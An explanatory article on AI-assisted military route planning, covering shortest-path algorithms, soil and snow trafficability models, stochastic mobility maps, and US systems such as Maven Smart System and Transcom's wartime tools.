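# AI route planning and navigation for troops and equipment in combat

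## What military route planners do and where they are used

Military route planning means deciding how troops, vehicles and supplies will travel when the ground, the weather or an enemy may stop them. It ranges from shipping a division's equipment across an ocean to steering one truck around a bog. Staffs did this work with maps, scouts and arithmetic long before they had computers. Since the 1980s armies have also tried to automate parts of it, and some of the software now includes machine-learning models, which are trained on data instead of programmed with explicit rules.

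A route planner is software that proposes a path using a fixed algorithm, a learned model or both. Much of what armed forces have bought as AI is broader decision support software, which gathers information and proposes options but leaves the formal decision to a person. The difference matters when reading the evidence, because a system can report on a thousand movements every morning without choosing any of their routes.

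### Four scales of movement

U.S. Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops and cargo worldwide for all the American combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. A war plan at this level comes with a database of movements, called *time-phased force and deployment data*. Under the American definition, which the Estonian dictionary portal Sõnaveeb reproduces, this data includes the units to deploy, the order in which they should arrive, their routing and the transport they need.

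Software then checks whether the available ships and aircraft could do all that. USTRANSCOM's *Total Transportation Feasibility Model*, an undated project sheet, describes how planners test deployment databases in the JFAST model and proposes adding air refuelling to it. Another model, the Analysis of Mobility Platform, simulates movement by air, sea, road, rail and pipeline. Argonne National Laboratory lists algorithms for selecting the mode of transport and the port among that model's uses, and calls the resulting routes "near-optimal". So software has been choosing routes at this scale for some time, at least on paper.

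Developing the plan around those calculations takes longer. In *All According to Plan*, Hammond, Dean and Delts (2025) say a complete war plan takes 24 to 36 months to develop. They write that plans are still kept in Microsoft Office and PDF files, and that staff must transfer the contents into tactical systems. They work on an Army project to replace those files, so they have an interest in criticizing them, but their example of slow planning is hard to dismiss: an update of the Iraq invasion plan that began in late 2001 took about sixteen months.

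Within a theatre, the region where a force is operating, staff must work out which units will run short of which supplies and when, then find the trucks or boats to reach them, and finally plan the route. Maj. Gen. Gavin Gardner, who heads the Army's 8th Theater Sustainment Command in the Pacific, told Defense One (2025) that the command's ability to use AI was "terrible" and that his staff loved Excel. A year later, Hlad (2026) reported in *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* on the Army's use of both in Gardner's region.

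Convoy commanders have to share roads with other users. The U.S. Army's *AE Reg 55-1* (2005), a regulation for units in Europe, made them responsible for submitting a bid for the movement, reconnoitring unfamiliar routes on the map and on the ground, and ensuring that the risks were assessed. Timing can matter as much as the choice of route. *Determine Critical Points*, an Army transport lesson, gives the example of two convoys arriving at the same crossroads, where one must wait for the other to clear it. Computers are well suited to the calculations for large road movements, which become "complicated and repetitious" according to another lesson, *Scheduling Traffic*. That lesson recommends using conversion tables.

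*Science and Technology Demonstration Highlights ERDC's Accomplishments* (Hames, 2026) describes ENROUTE, a newer tool that assesses whether a road can withstand a convoy's traffic. The Army's Engineer Research and Development Center (ERDC) demonstrated it in September 2025. Staff enter the pavement structure and each vehicle's type and weight. The software calculates how many passes the convoy can make over that stretch, accounting for climate, and returns a go or no-go based on whether the mission requires more passes than that.

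When a single vehicle leaves the road, the map has no junctions to route between, so the planner lays a grid over the ground and treats each cell as a possible position for the vehicle. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Winter Route Planning Algorithm* (2025) announced the initial rollout and testing of such a tool for snow. The tool combines terrain data, snowpack conditions and vehicle characteristics.

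An uncrewed vehicle needs more than one layer of planning. *Tactical Route Planning*, a mid-1990s review by Benton, Iyengar and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that planned a cross-country route to a nearby road, searched the road network, and left the road again close to its destination. When the robot met a fallen tree or a shell crater, a reflex layer tried a short detour. If the detour failed, the upper layer replanned the whole journey from the robot's current position, even if that meant driving back the way it had come.

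### Route graphs and shortest paths

Route planners at all four scales use a route graph, which reduces a map to points, called nodes, and the stretches that join them, called edges. The nodes are ports and airfields for worldwide lift, junctions and bridges for a convoy, and grid cells for off-road movement. Each edge has a weight, the number that the planner assigns to crossing it. The weight may be the time in minutes, or a blend of time, fuel, difficulty and danger. The best route is the chain of edges from start to finish with the lowest total weight.

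Suppose a truck has to carry shells from a depot to an artillery battery, and the map shows three places in between: a crossroads, a village and a bridge. The driving times in minutes are:

- depot to crossroads, 20
- depot to village, 25
- depot to bridge, 40
- crossroads to bridge, 10
- village to battery, 50
- bridge to battery, 30

Anyone can find the best route through five nodes by eye, but nobody can do it with fifty thousand. The usual method for a network that large is the algorithm the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. For every node, it records the lowest total weight found so far for a route from the start. At each step it takes the unsettled node with the lowest total and marks that total as final. Then it checks whether going through that node gives any neighbour a lower total.

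| Node settled (final cost) | Crossroads | Village | Bridge | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot (0) | 20 | 25 | 40 | unknown |
| Crossroads (20) | final | 25 | 30 | unknown |
| Village (25) | final | final | 30 | 75 |
| Bridge (30) | final | final | final | 60 |
| Battery (60) | final | final | final | final |

The 60-minute route to the battery crosses the bridge, and the 30-minute route to the bridge goes through the crossroads, so the full route is depot, crossroads, bridge, battery. The direct road to the bridge would have taken ten minutes longer. A node's time is final once the node is settled, because every unsettled node is at least as far away and no edge has a negative travel time, so no route found later can be faster. The battery first appeared in the table at 75 minutes, through the village, and a search that stopped there would have returned this slower route.

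The guarantee covers only the search, not the accuracy of the travel times. If mud or shelling adds more than fifteen minutes to the stretch between the bridge and the battery, the village road becomes the better route. The software will still return the bridge route if nobody has entered the delay.

A*, an algorithm from 1968, saves work by adding an estimate of the remaining cost to each node's figure. The estimate can be the time needed to cover the straight-line distance at top speed. Suppose the estimates to the battery are 35 minutes from the crossroads, 45 from the village and 28 from the bridge. The crossroads now scores 20 plus 35, or 55, and the village 25 plus 45, or 70. The search settles the crossroads, then the bridge at 58, then the battery at 60, and never examines the road out of the village. The route it finds is still guaranteed to be the best, provided that every cost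 is positive and the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost.

In the example, A* lets the computer skip only one node, but it can skip many more on a large grid. A square of ground 100 kilometres on a side has a million cells at 100-metre spacing and ten billion at one-metre spacing.

### From terrain grids to learned models

The US Army was looking at these methods by 1984, when the contractor Smart Systems Technology produced *Intelligent Advisors for Cross-Country Route Planning* for the Army's Engineer Topographic Laboratories. The report aimed to help intelligence officers work out where enemy and friendly vehicles could go. Its criteria for a good route still apply. A route might need to be fast, use few resources, stay out of sight of enemy positions, stay close to cover, or avoid bridges and tunnels that make obvious targets.

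The basic method was a search on a grid. Costs spread outward from the starting cell in rings, which became distorted where the terrain slowed the vehicle. The simplest version assigned the same cost to entering a cell from any side, which let the search stop as soon as it reached the goal. Smart Systems Technology pointed out that on real ground, driving up, down and across a hillside are different problems, and a vehicle that can climb a slope may be unable to cross it sideways.

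The contractor also found faults that better hardware would not fix. A planner can combine several aims into one weighted score, but with many aims it is hard to predict which one will suffer in the chosen route. Asking for alternatives does not help much, because the next-best routes differ from the best by only a few cells and a commander would consider them the same route. The proposed remedy was to plan with corridors, stretches of passable country that Army intelligence officers already drew on their maps. A cross-country route then consists of a few dozen pieces at most, and an officer can compare routes that differ meaningfully and see the advantages of each.

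A decade later, Benton and colleagues found that Dijkstra's algorithm and A* were the most popular approaches to off-road planning. Actual use remained limited, which they attributed to the maps. Most terrain data had 100-metre spacing, which can miss many obstacles.

None of this software used machine learning. Given the same graph and costs, a fixed algorithm finds the same lowest total every time, and an analyst who dislikes the route can trace it back to particular numbers. A learned model gets its behaviour from examples or simulated trials, so it can handle things that nobody knows how to write down as rules, but its mistakes are harder to trace. A learned planner is software that relies on such a model for some or all of the choice of route.

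In practice, machine learning tends to supply inputs to the route search more than it carries out the search itself. A model trained on past drives or imagery can help set the search's edge weights by estimating how fast a vehicle will cross a piece of ground, although engineers can also calculate such figures from physical formulas. A model can also forecast which units will need fuel or shells, and these forecasts determine which journeys are planned.

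Perception is a third function. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* (2026) describes a prototype, demonstrated in April 2026, that uses sensors and AI software on vehicles and robots to find explosive hazards. A planner can use such a detection to rule out a route segment that the map shows as open.

In the most ambitious use, a model proposes the plan itself. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT as an experimental tool meant to cut the drafting of courses of action from hours or days to seconds. In Project Odin, another Army effort, units were already trying out applications for watching live data on fuel, weather, terrain and unit positions, while the generator of courses of action was still in research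 and development, according to Lafontaine (2025) in *Army researchers turn battlefield data into decision dominance tool for NGC2*.

### Maven Smart System and the 2026 Iran war

Much of the recent American evidence involves one platform, Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the platform to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The data company Palantir is the main software integrator. The system combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar, documents and reports on friendly units on one map. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label objects in the imagery, and large language models let staff query the data in plain English.

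Those language models had been Anthropic's Claude, but their supply became uncertain in 2026. Anthropic refused contract terms that would have lifted its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded with a designation that requires its vendors to remove Claude from their military products, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The platform has still spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported more than 100,000 in September 2026. The Pentagon had decided that March to make it a program of record, a formally approved acquisition with its own budget line. These user counts are weak evidence of how much the platform is used to plan movement, because Maven began as a tool for intelligence and targeting and most users presumably still use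 it for that.

Transcom began using Maven in 2025 to improve the command's awareness of its own operations, according to *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (Defense Daily, 2025). When the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026, Transcom moved data scientists and engineers from their own building to the floor of its operations centre. Operators brought them problems, and the data scientists and engineers had 24 hours to produce a first working version of a tool. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said in an interview for *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) that they produced about 33 apps in the first two weeks. Some were still in use in November.

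Samuelson described one tool that picked out and summarised incoming State Department cables likely to affect Transcom, such as those about access to bases or restrictions on overflight. Another summarised 24 hours of aircraft movements and cargo flows for the commander, Gen. Randall Reed, showing what had moved and how much of it was late. It took about 15 seconds to do a job that used to take four or five people hours.

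In both cases the software describes traffic or the conditions for it, and people draw the routes. The cable tool comes closest to routing, because closed airspace removes an edge from the worldwide graph, and planners who learn of a closure sooner can route around it sooner. The 15 seconds measure speed, which is useful only if the summary also includes the late aircraft that matters.

DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* reported in April that Transcom was rerouting aircraft and other assets through alternative ports and airfields during the war. Reed credited information technology and "smart" systems with giving the commands a shared picture and speeding up the development of options. Reed was describing the staff's view of the problem, which is little evidence that software chose the airfields.

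By September Reed was going further, telling a conference that AI "allows us to randomize routes", according to Lawrence (2026) in *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*. Despite the present tense, this is best read as an aim, because Reed was describing a shift away from predictable routing that he wanted Transcom to make. In the same speech he listed scarce data, flawed synthetic data and a shortage of computing power as obstacles. The command was still building the data layer such a system would run on.

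### Navigator and systems abroad

A second American system is at an earlier stage. On 11 June 2026 Gallatin AI, a company founded in 2024, announced an 18-month contract with III Armored Corps, the Army's main armoured headquarters, for a logistics platform called Navigator. Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software* (2026) reports that Navigator maps where supplies are and where they are going, and forecasts consumption of everything from fuel and ammunition to spare parts. It also helps staff develop and compare courses of action, and connects to the simulations in which they rehearse. Navigator runs inside Maven Smart System, and the company plans to validate it over several live exercises.

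The contract shows that Navigator was bought for exercises and operational planning. It is not evidence that Navigator has been used to move supplies under fire. Its machine learning appears to be used to forecast demand. Choosing a route is not one of the four functions, although a company picture shows Navigator tracking a convoy's progress on a handheld device.

Evidence from other countries is thinner still. NATO allies use Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), by two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with decision support. Like Maven, these systems gather and interpret data from many sources, but the decisions they support usually concern targets. Apart from the ground robots that carry supplies to Ukrainian positions,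 the public record on software that plans movement is largely American, probably partly because of secrecy.

### The missing route map

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco supply the most detailed account of what it would take to get from tracking to routing. They start from a side effect of success. Maven has helped artillery units to find and strike targets much faster, so the guns will run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up as well. Resupply has four steps:

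1. Staff forecast how much ammunition the guns will need, from the tempo of operations, the planned targets and the enemy's situation.
2. They collect figures from every unit on what it holds and what it has fired. The units' reports look up to 72 hours ahead and have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.
3. They check those figures by hand, find out what is available along the supply chain, and write the order.
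4. They plan and run the distribution, which means finding transport and agreeing the movement with the supply points, the receiving units and the commanders whose ground the trucks will cross.

Maven already holds the targets, which are the key information for the first step. An Army project called LOG TAK is working on faster and more accurate digital reports for the second step. The third step would need live data on depots and transport units. The software could then continuously update a draft order for a commander to approve.

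The fourth step, which involves routes, depends on a live "route map" that Maven does not yet have. The map would show where vehicles can move, what obstacles are in their way and how likely they are to survive the trip. ERDC and the Army Geospatial Center are developing similar tools. With such a map, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce delivery plans in minutes, much as parcel companies do. Their forecast rests on this analogy because the system they describe does not exist, and they list operational risks that would come with it.

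They think the main obstacle is access to data rather than programming, since parcel companies solve scheduling problems of this kind every day. Much of the data is held by individual units in slides and home-made spreadsheets, and its owners hesitate to share it for fear that others will misread it or find errors. The Pentagon has been issuing instructions to share data since at least 2006. These have worked tolerably well for the positions of friendly units, but there has been little progress on the location of ammunition and the availability of trucks and drivers. Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, made the same point at a conference in June, saying that winning a contested logistics fight depends on "having access to data" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

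The diagnosis is persuasive for trucks, drivers and shells, and it fits with Gardner's staff and their spreadsheets, but it seems too hopeful for the route map. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count the condition and security of the route network among the information that already exists somewhere in the force. Some of it does, but no unit has a spreadsheet recording that a culvert collapsed an hour ago or that a drone crew has begun watching a crossroads, and ordering units to share data won't produce that information. Someone has to go and look, or a model has to estimate it. A parcel company can usually assume the road is usable, and as the two researchers note, it does not deliver off-road or in contested territory.

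## Predicting whether the ground will carry the vehicle

Trafficability is the ability of ground to carry a given vehicle. A wet field that stops a loaded truck may carry a heavier tracked vehicle, because tracks spread the weight. A go/no-go map shows where one vehicle should be able to pass. A mixed convoy therefore needs several maps, or one drawn for the vehicle most likely to get stuck.

Before searching for a route, the planner uses these predictions to remove from the route graph any edge that crosses no-go ground. It also converts the predicted speed on passable ground into a travel time, so a 100-metre cell takes 20 seconds to cross at 18 kilometres an hour.

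### Soil strength and the rating cone index

A vehicle gets stuck in soft ground because it sinks, its wheels or tracks spin, or both. Sinking and spinning both depend on the soil's shear strength, which is its resistance to one layer sliding over another. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 02-2-619A Soft Soil Mobility* (2016) describes the standard field instrument, a rod with a 30-degree cone at its tip. A soldier pushes it slowly into the ground and reads the resistance, called the cone index, from a dial in pounds per square inch of the cone's base. The dial goes up to 300 with the larger of the two standard cones.

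Traffic can weaken soil, and wet clay that holds up the first wheel may turn to paste under the fourth. To allow for this, engineers take a sample, measure its cone index, strike it 100 times with a small drop hammer and measure it again. The strength afterwards divided by the strength before is the remolding index. Multiplying the two gives the rating cone index:

RCI = cone index × remolding index

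Soil with a cone index of 80 that keeps 60% of its strength has a rating cone index of 48.

A vehicle's matching number is its vehicle cone index, the lowest soil strength on which it can consistently complete one pass. To find it, testers drive the vehicle at walking pace through a lane of natural soil two or three vehicle lengths long, reverse along the same ruts, and repeat until it gets stuck. After testing on soils of different strengths, they plot the number of passes against the rating cone index and read off the strength that corresponds to a single pass. A vehicle with a vehicle cone index of 30 can cross soil with a rating cone index of 48.

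Engineers can also estimate the figure from a vehicle's dimensions. Take an imaginary truck with 10,000 pounds on each axle, two tyres per axle, each 46 inches across and 14 inches wide, and 16 inches of ground clearance. It has an automatic gearbox, adequate power and no tyre chains. The formula first produces a mobility index (MI) from contact pressure, weight, tyre width and clearance:

MI = (15.53 × 1.38) / 0.24 + 5 − 1.6 ≈ 93

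A second formula, fitted to field trials, turns this into a vehicle cone index:

VCI = (11.48 + 0.2 MI − 39.2 / (MI + 3.74)) × DCF

DCF is a correction for how far the tyres flatten under load. It equals 1 when they flatten by 15% of their section height, and the truck then needs a soil strength of about 30. If the driver lets out enough air to double the flattening, the correction falls to 0.84 and the truck needs only 25. Lowering the tyre pressure can therefore change a field from no-go to go for the same truck, and a planner without the tyre pressure may give the wrong verdict.

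The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command says that trafficability prediction was conceived as a "very inexact science". Soil strength can vary widely over a small area and with depth, so the command's test procedure requires at least ten cone readings for each wheel track. The procedure also leaves out some of the worst conditions, since testers should not work in rain or on frozen soil, and it does not cover peat, trees or solid obstacles.

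Frozen ground can carry vehicles that would sink into it in spring, so a planner needs to know when the ground will freeze and thaw. Parker, Witte and colleagues (2025) cite the war in Ukraine as the most recent example of this problem. In *Mobility Testing on Frost Susceptible Soils at Field Capacity*, they measured the maximum tractive force of three classes of vehicle on peat and silt holding as much water as those soils retain after draining. The tests covered unfrozen, partially frozen, fully frozen and partially thawed ground.

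### The NATO Reference Mobility Model

Military staff cannot measure soil strength with a cone penetrometer in every field on the way to an objective, especially those the enemy holds. The usual substitute is the NATO Reference Mobility Model, a simulation that two US Army research centres developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Its original purpose was to compare vehicle designs, but armies later used it to choose which vehicles to buy and to support operational planning.

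The model gets from map data to a speed in four steps:

1. Analysts line up layers of data on elevation, soil, moisture and vegetation, and divide the map into terrain units, patches within which those properties are roughly uniform.
2. The software estimates the strength of the soil in each unit.
3. It compares that strength with what the vehicle needs, and checks whether a slope, an obstacle or dense vegetation would stop the vehicle anyway.
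4. Where the vehicle can pass, the software calculates the speed that each factor would allow and keeps the lowest.

Suppose the soil limits a vehicle to 22 kilometres an hour, the slope to 18, the driver's view ahead to 30, and the roughness the crew can tolerate to 14. The vehicle crosses at the lowest of these speeds, 14 kilometres an hour, or about 26 seconds per 100 metres. Better soil data would change the predicted speed only if it brought the soil limit below 14, so the most useful thing to survey depends on which limit is lowest.

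The second step usually relies on moisture, because weather data can supply an estimate of it. *Soil Strength*, part of a US Army text on cold regions, gives a formula fitted to more than 1,000 field and laboratory tests:

RCI = exp(c₁ − c₂ ln MC)

MC is the soil's moisture content as a percentage of weight, and the two constants depend on the type of soil. Gravel gets the maximum score of 300 whatever the weather, and peat gets zero. Assuming that peat has no strength is safe for a convoy in summer, but it could rule out a frozen bog that would have held the vehicles.

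Vegetation and bridges need their own calculations. For trees, planners need to know how much force it takes to push a stem over and whether the vehicle can deliver that force without damage. NATO's (2021) guidance for the model's successor treats trunks thicker than two inches as stiff and thinner ones as partly flexible. For bridges, military engineers assign load classes to both the bridge and the vehicle, and the vehicle may cross if its class is no higher than the bridge's. A bridge's class cannot be derived from soil data, and its accuracy depends on the last inspection.

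The old model's main weakness is that it is empirical. It reduces the soil to one number and the vehicle to another, and relates them with a curve fitted to past trials. The curve works well for vehicles like those in the trials. The early version left out tyre flattening because most military tyres of the time flattened by about the same 15%. When radial tyres and systems for changing pressure on the move became common, the Army had to add the correction used in the truck example. Similarly, nobody can be sure that the curve applies to a small robot with unusual wheels.

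### What the next generation changes

NATO's guidance calls the old model "inherently limited and difficult to adapt". The Next-Generation NATO Reference Mobility Model is an open specification rather than a single program. Any set of tools qualifies if it combines mapping software, a three-dimensional simulation of the vehicle, a model of the soil under it and a calculation of uncertainty, and produces probabilistic maps. For self-driving vehicles, the specification also requires models of cameras, lidar and other sensors, because what a vehicle can detect ahead may limit its speed more than the soil does.

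The biggest change is in the treatment of soil. The simpler of the two permitted methods calculates forces at each wheel or track. Engineers press flat plates of different sizes into the ground and record how far they sink, which lets them fit a formula that the vehicle researcher M. G. Bekker developed:

p = (k_c / b + k_φ) zⁿ

Here p is the pressure, b the width of the plate and z the depth of sinkage, while the other three terms describe the soil. A rotating ring measures how the soil resists sideways force. That resistance builds up as the surfaces slide past each other, so a driven wheel has to slip a little before it grips. An engineer can use the two measurements to calculate sinkage and traction for a vehicle that has never been in a field trial.

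The complex method splits the soil into pieces about the size of a tyre's tread blocks and calculates how they deform and flow. The gain in detail is expensive:

| Method | Treatment of the soil | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Cone index, as in the old model | One strength value for the whole vehicle | Faster than real time |
| Simple soil mechanics | Pressure, sinkage and slip under each wheel or track | From faster than real time to minutes |
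| Complex soil mechanics | Three-dimensional movement of small pieces of soil | Six hours to a week |

The new methods also need far more data. NATO wants height measurements spaced at no more than a fifth of the size of the vehicle's running gear, and ideally a tenth. For a wheel one metre across, that means a reading every 10 to 20 centimetres. The terrain data that Benton and colleagues complained about in the 1990s had one every 100 metres. According to the NATO standard, the map data now available is coarser than it recommends and may not meet the simulation's needs. The standard also recommends storing high-resolution elevation data separately, because combining it with the other layers could produce a file too large to process.

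The most useful change for a planner may be a required tag on each soil value showing whether it was measured, inferred, taken from an old dataset or made up for a study. This is also one of the easier changes to make. Two fields can have the same predicted strength even though a soldier tested one with a penetrometer last week and the prediction for the other is based only on a soil map and a formula. With the tags, a staff officer can see which field to send a reconnaissance patrol to.

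### Stochastic maps and what "reliable" means

A deterministic mobility map uses one value for each property of the ground to calculate one speed. A stochastic map repeats the calculation with values drawn from a range and records how often the vehicle achieves a given result. *Framework of Reliability-Based Stochastic Mobility Map* (Choi, Gaul and colleagues, 2018) compared the two for a wheeled vehicle. In the study region, the vehicle had only a 25% probability of reaching the speed shown on the deterministic map.

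Reliability here means the chance of achieving the indicated speed. A truck that manages 20 kilometres an hour where the map indicates 30 counts as a failure, so a reliability of 25% does not mean that the vehicle gets stuck three times out of four. Choi and colleagues obtained the figure by comparing one computation with many others, not by driving across the region, so it depends on how much they assumed the soil and slopes could vary.

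Even a good deterministic map should overestimate the speed about half the time by this measure. If one property controlled the speed and the map used its middle value, half of the possible values would give a slower result. When several properties matter, the worst one sets the speed, so the chance of reaching the indicated speed can drop well below half. With two independent, equally tight limits, each has an even chance of being worse than expected, and the vehicle reaches the indicated speed only when neither is, which happens 25% of the time. Choi and colleagues' region was surely more complicated, but the example shows how a map can use sensible averages throughout and still overestimate the speed most of the time.

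They built the stochastic map in three stages. First, they described how each property varies. For each soil type, they took the lowest and highest values in engineering databases and fitted a bell curve that put 99% of cases between them. If the databases listed cohesion (the stickiness of the soil) from 2 to 12 kilopascals, the average would be 7 and the standard deviation about 1.9. For slope, they generated many versions of the height map with random errors and calculated the slope from each.

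The second stage made the computation feasible. NATO suggests that a reliable high-resolution map may need at least 10,000 draws at every cell. A square of ground 10 kilometres on a side has a million cells at 10-metre spacing, so mapping it would take ten billion runs of a simulation that can take hours. Choi and colleagues ran the detailed simulation for a selected set of soils and slopes, then fitted a surrogate model, which quickly approximates the vehicle's speed for combinations in between. They used a form of kriging, known in machine learning as Gaussian process regression. This physics-based map therefore already contains a learned model, trained on results from the detailed simulation.

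The last stage was to draw soil and slope values for each cell and use the surrogate to calculate a speed for each draw. Suppose that, for one cell, 2,500 of 10,000 draws give a speed of at least 30 kilometres an hour and 9,000 give at least 12. A map at 90% reliability would show 12 for that cell. A staff that plans with 12 instead of 30 will expect a later arrival and be wrong less often. The go/no-go map works the same way but uses the share of draws in which the vehicle keeps moving.

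The Pentagon's media distribution service, DVIDS, describes the finished product as a map of go and no-go areas with an estimate of its reliability, for use by a driver "human or otherwise". That estimate can be wrong even when its random sampling error is small. With 10,000 draws, the sampling error for an estimate of 90% is only about 0.3 percentage points, but if the soil map labels clay as sand, every draw comes from the wrong soil. Soil properties also vary together, so a program that draws each one separately can produce combinations not found in real soils. Engineers ran into this problem at a NATO demonstration in Michigan in 2018, and the standard now calls for modelling the correlations.

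### Winter Route Planning

Snow poses many of the same problems as soft soil, and its depth and strength can change overnight. The Winter Route Planning algorithm from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers is one of the few publicly described tools that combine a mobility model with a route search. It uses weather and terrain data to predict the depth and density of the snowpack, and then how much that snow will resist the particular vehicle. Its graph covers both roads and open country, so a route can leave a road and rejoin it later.

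Mark Bodie, who described the algorithm at a 2025 conference, defined its aim as finding low-risk routes that minimise the energy the vehicle needs. That energy goes into compacting snow, pushing over trees and climbing. In an invented example, a 20-tonne vehicle weighs about 196 kilonewtons. If deep snow resists its motion with a force equal to 15% of that weight, crossing 100 metres on the flat takes about 2.9 megajoules. A five-metre climb adds about another megajoule. On a flat, packed road with 3% resistance, the same distance takes about 0.6 megajoules. The planner should therefore choose the road even if it is nearly five times as long as the flat route through the snow.

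On a steep descent, gravity does more work than the snow absorbs, which would make the calculated energy use negative. Dijkstra's algorithm is not guaranteed to find the lowest-energy route when an edge has a negative weight. Setting a minimum of zero avoids this and is realistic for a diesel truck, which recovers no fuel going downhill.

Users enter a start and a destination in the Tactical Assault Kit, the Army's widely used map software, and the route appears next to the vehicle's live position. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, users can request the quickest or most fuel-efficient route, and choose roads, open country or a mixture. The tool also exports routes as files that ordinary mapping software can display. In a field test at the Camp Ethan Allen site in Vermont, Bodie's team compared predicted routes and completion times with the actual ones. They called the results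 "favorable", but a convoy commander can't tell from that how much extra time to allow.

Total energy can also hide an impassable spot, because a route may need little energy overall and still include a drift where resistance exceeds the available traction. The planner has to delete that edge, which requires a depth limit for the vehicle.

Bodie (2025), in *Effect of Snow Subduction on Vehicle Mobility*, found that snow forced under a vehicle's belly reduces the depth at which it gets stuck. When a vehicle sinks further than its ground clearance, it begins to plough the snow and pushes some of it under the belly. Compressing this snow takes extra force and lifts some of the weight off the tracks or tyres, so they grip less just when the vehicle needs more grip. For a vehicle with a ground pressure of 103 kilopascals, including this snow in the simulation reduced the depth at which the vehicle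 got stuck from 0.70 metres to 0.59 metres.

A planner using the first figure would send the vehicle into 65 centimetres of snow with some confidence. Both depths come from simulation, and the model used the snowpack's overall density without its separate layers. Bodie intends to add the layers and grain size, so the exact limit may change again. But leaving out the effect makes the forecast too optimistic, and existing tools have related gaps. According to an abstract in *Publication news*, from the International Society for Terrain-Vehicle Systems (ISTVS), the snow models in the NATO model and other Army software are generally based on tests in shallow to moderate snow and do not adequately capture the forces of ploughing through deep snow.

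### Stale weather and learned estimates

Rain can make firm soil too weak to carry a vehicle. Suppose the truck that needs a rating cone index of 30 has to cross a field that was rated at 50 when its moisture content was 25%. If rain raises the moisture content to 30%, and the moisture constant c₂ is 3 (an illustrative value), the rating falls to 50 × (25/30)³, or about 29, which is just below what the truck needs. A map based on yesterday's weather would still show the field as "go" by a comfortable margin. If warned, the driver might still get through by letting air out of the tyres.

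Machine learning could shorten the time it takes to update a trafficability map after the weather changes. A model trained to estimate soil strength from satellite images and recent weather could update a whole region at once. NATO describes inferring soil moisture and strength as a nascent area of research, and work published in 2025 and 2026 mostly estimates quantities related to trafficability rather than trafficability itself.

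In *Machine Learning Detection of Road Surface Conditions*, Sutter, Sulia and colleagues (2025) classify the state of New York roads from traffic camera images and weather data. This is close to what a convoy needs in winter, and they designed the model to generalise. But it needs a working camera beside the road. An army might have that around its home bases and ports, but much less often near the front, where drones would have to supply the images.

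Satellite images cover more ground, but the soil measurements used to label them are less reliable. *Machine Learning Models for Soil Parameter Prediction* (2025), which covers work on farm soil using satellite, weather, clay and crop-yield data, recommends keeping the time between image and soil sample as short as possible, because rain can alter the surface in between. African soil records often lack accurate dates, which makes this matching difficult. Labeling would be harder still for a military model, which would need penetrometer readings taken close to the time of the image, on the kinds of ground where the army expects to fight. Few armies can have many such readings from across a border. The image also shows only the surface, while the vehicle depends on soil as much as a foot down.

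The vehicle can gather evidence about the ground as it drives. *Real-time Terrain Analysis for Off-road Autonomous Vehicles* (Lewis, Parameshwaran and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by the Army, uses a surrogate model to estimate a value describing the surface. Measurement noise was left out of both the training and the calibration, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a vibrating truck with dirty sensors. *NeSAM* (2026) presents a model of off-road vehicle motion that combines learned and symbolic parts and adapts to the soil. Adapting on the move should help a driver or an autopilot choose a safer speed, but it cannot help staff choose between two valleys the night before. Readings from the first vehicle could still improve the map for the rest of the column.

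### From one stretch to a whole route

A staff wants to know whether the convoy will arrive, and a map that gives a probability for each cell does not answer that directly. Suppose a route has ten stretches and each has a 95% chance of being passable. If the errors are independent, the chances multiply:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A route made entirely of ground that looks safe can still be blocked. If each stretch independently has a 95% chance of being passable, a route of ten stretches has about a 60% chance of being open from end to end, and a route of fifty has about an 8% chance. For a ten-stretch route to have a 90% chance, each stretch would need about a 99% chance of being passable.

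A route search can handle this by using −ln(p) as the edge weight, where p is the probability that a stretch is passable. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the route with the lowest total weight is the most likely to be passable. For the ten stretches, each edge has a weight of 0.051 and the route totals 0.51, which converts back to a 60% chance that the whole route is passable.

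The calculation changes if the stretches share the same source of error. If all ten cross the same clay and the only doubt is whether it rained last night, either every stretch is passable or none is, and the chance of completing the route is 95%. Real cases usually fall between this and full independence. If a common cause has a 2.5% chance of closing every stretch, and independent faults account for the rest of each stretch's 5% risk, the route has a 75% chance of being open.

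Shared errors make a single route look better, but they take away the value of a spare. The table adds a second route of ten stretches that has no stretch in common with the first:

| Errors between stretches | One route open | At least one of two routes open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 84% |
| Half shared | 75% | 92% |
| Fully shared | 95% | 95% |

The alternative route raises the chance of getting through by 24 percentage points if the errors are independent, but adds nothing if they are fully shared, because the rain that closes the first route also closes the second. A commander who wants a useful alternative should therefore look for different ground, such as a gravel ridge or a paved road, even if every stretch of it scores slightly worse on the map. Routes can also share errors in the software. If a snow model omits the snow under the vehicle's belly, its prediction for every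 route through 65 centimetres of snow is wrong.

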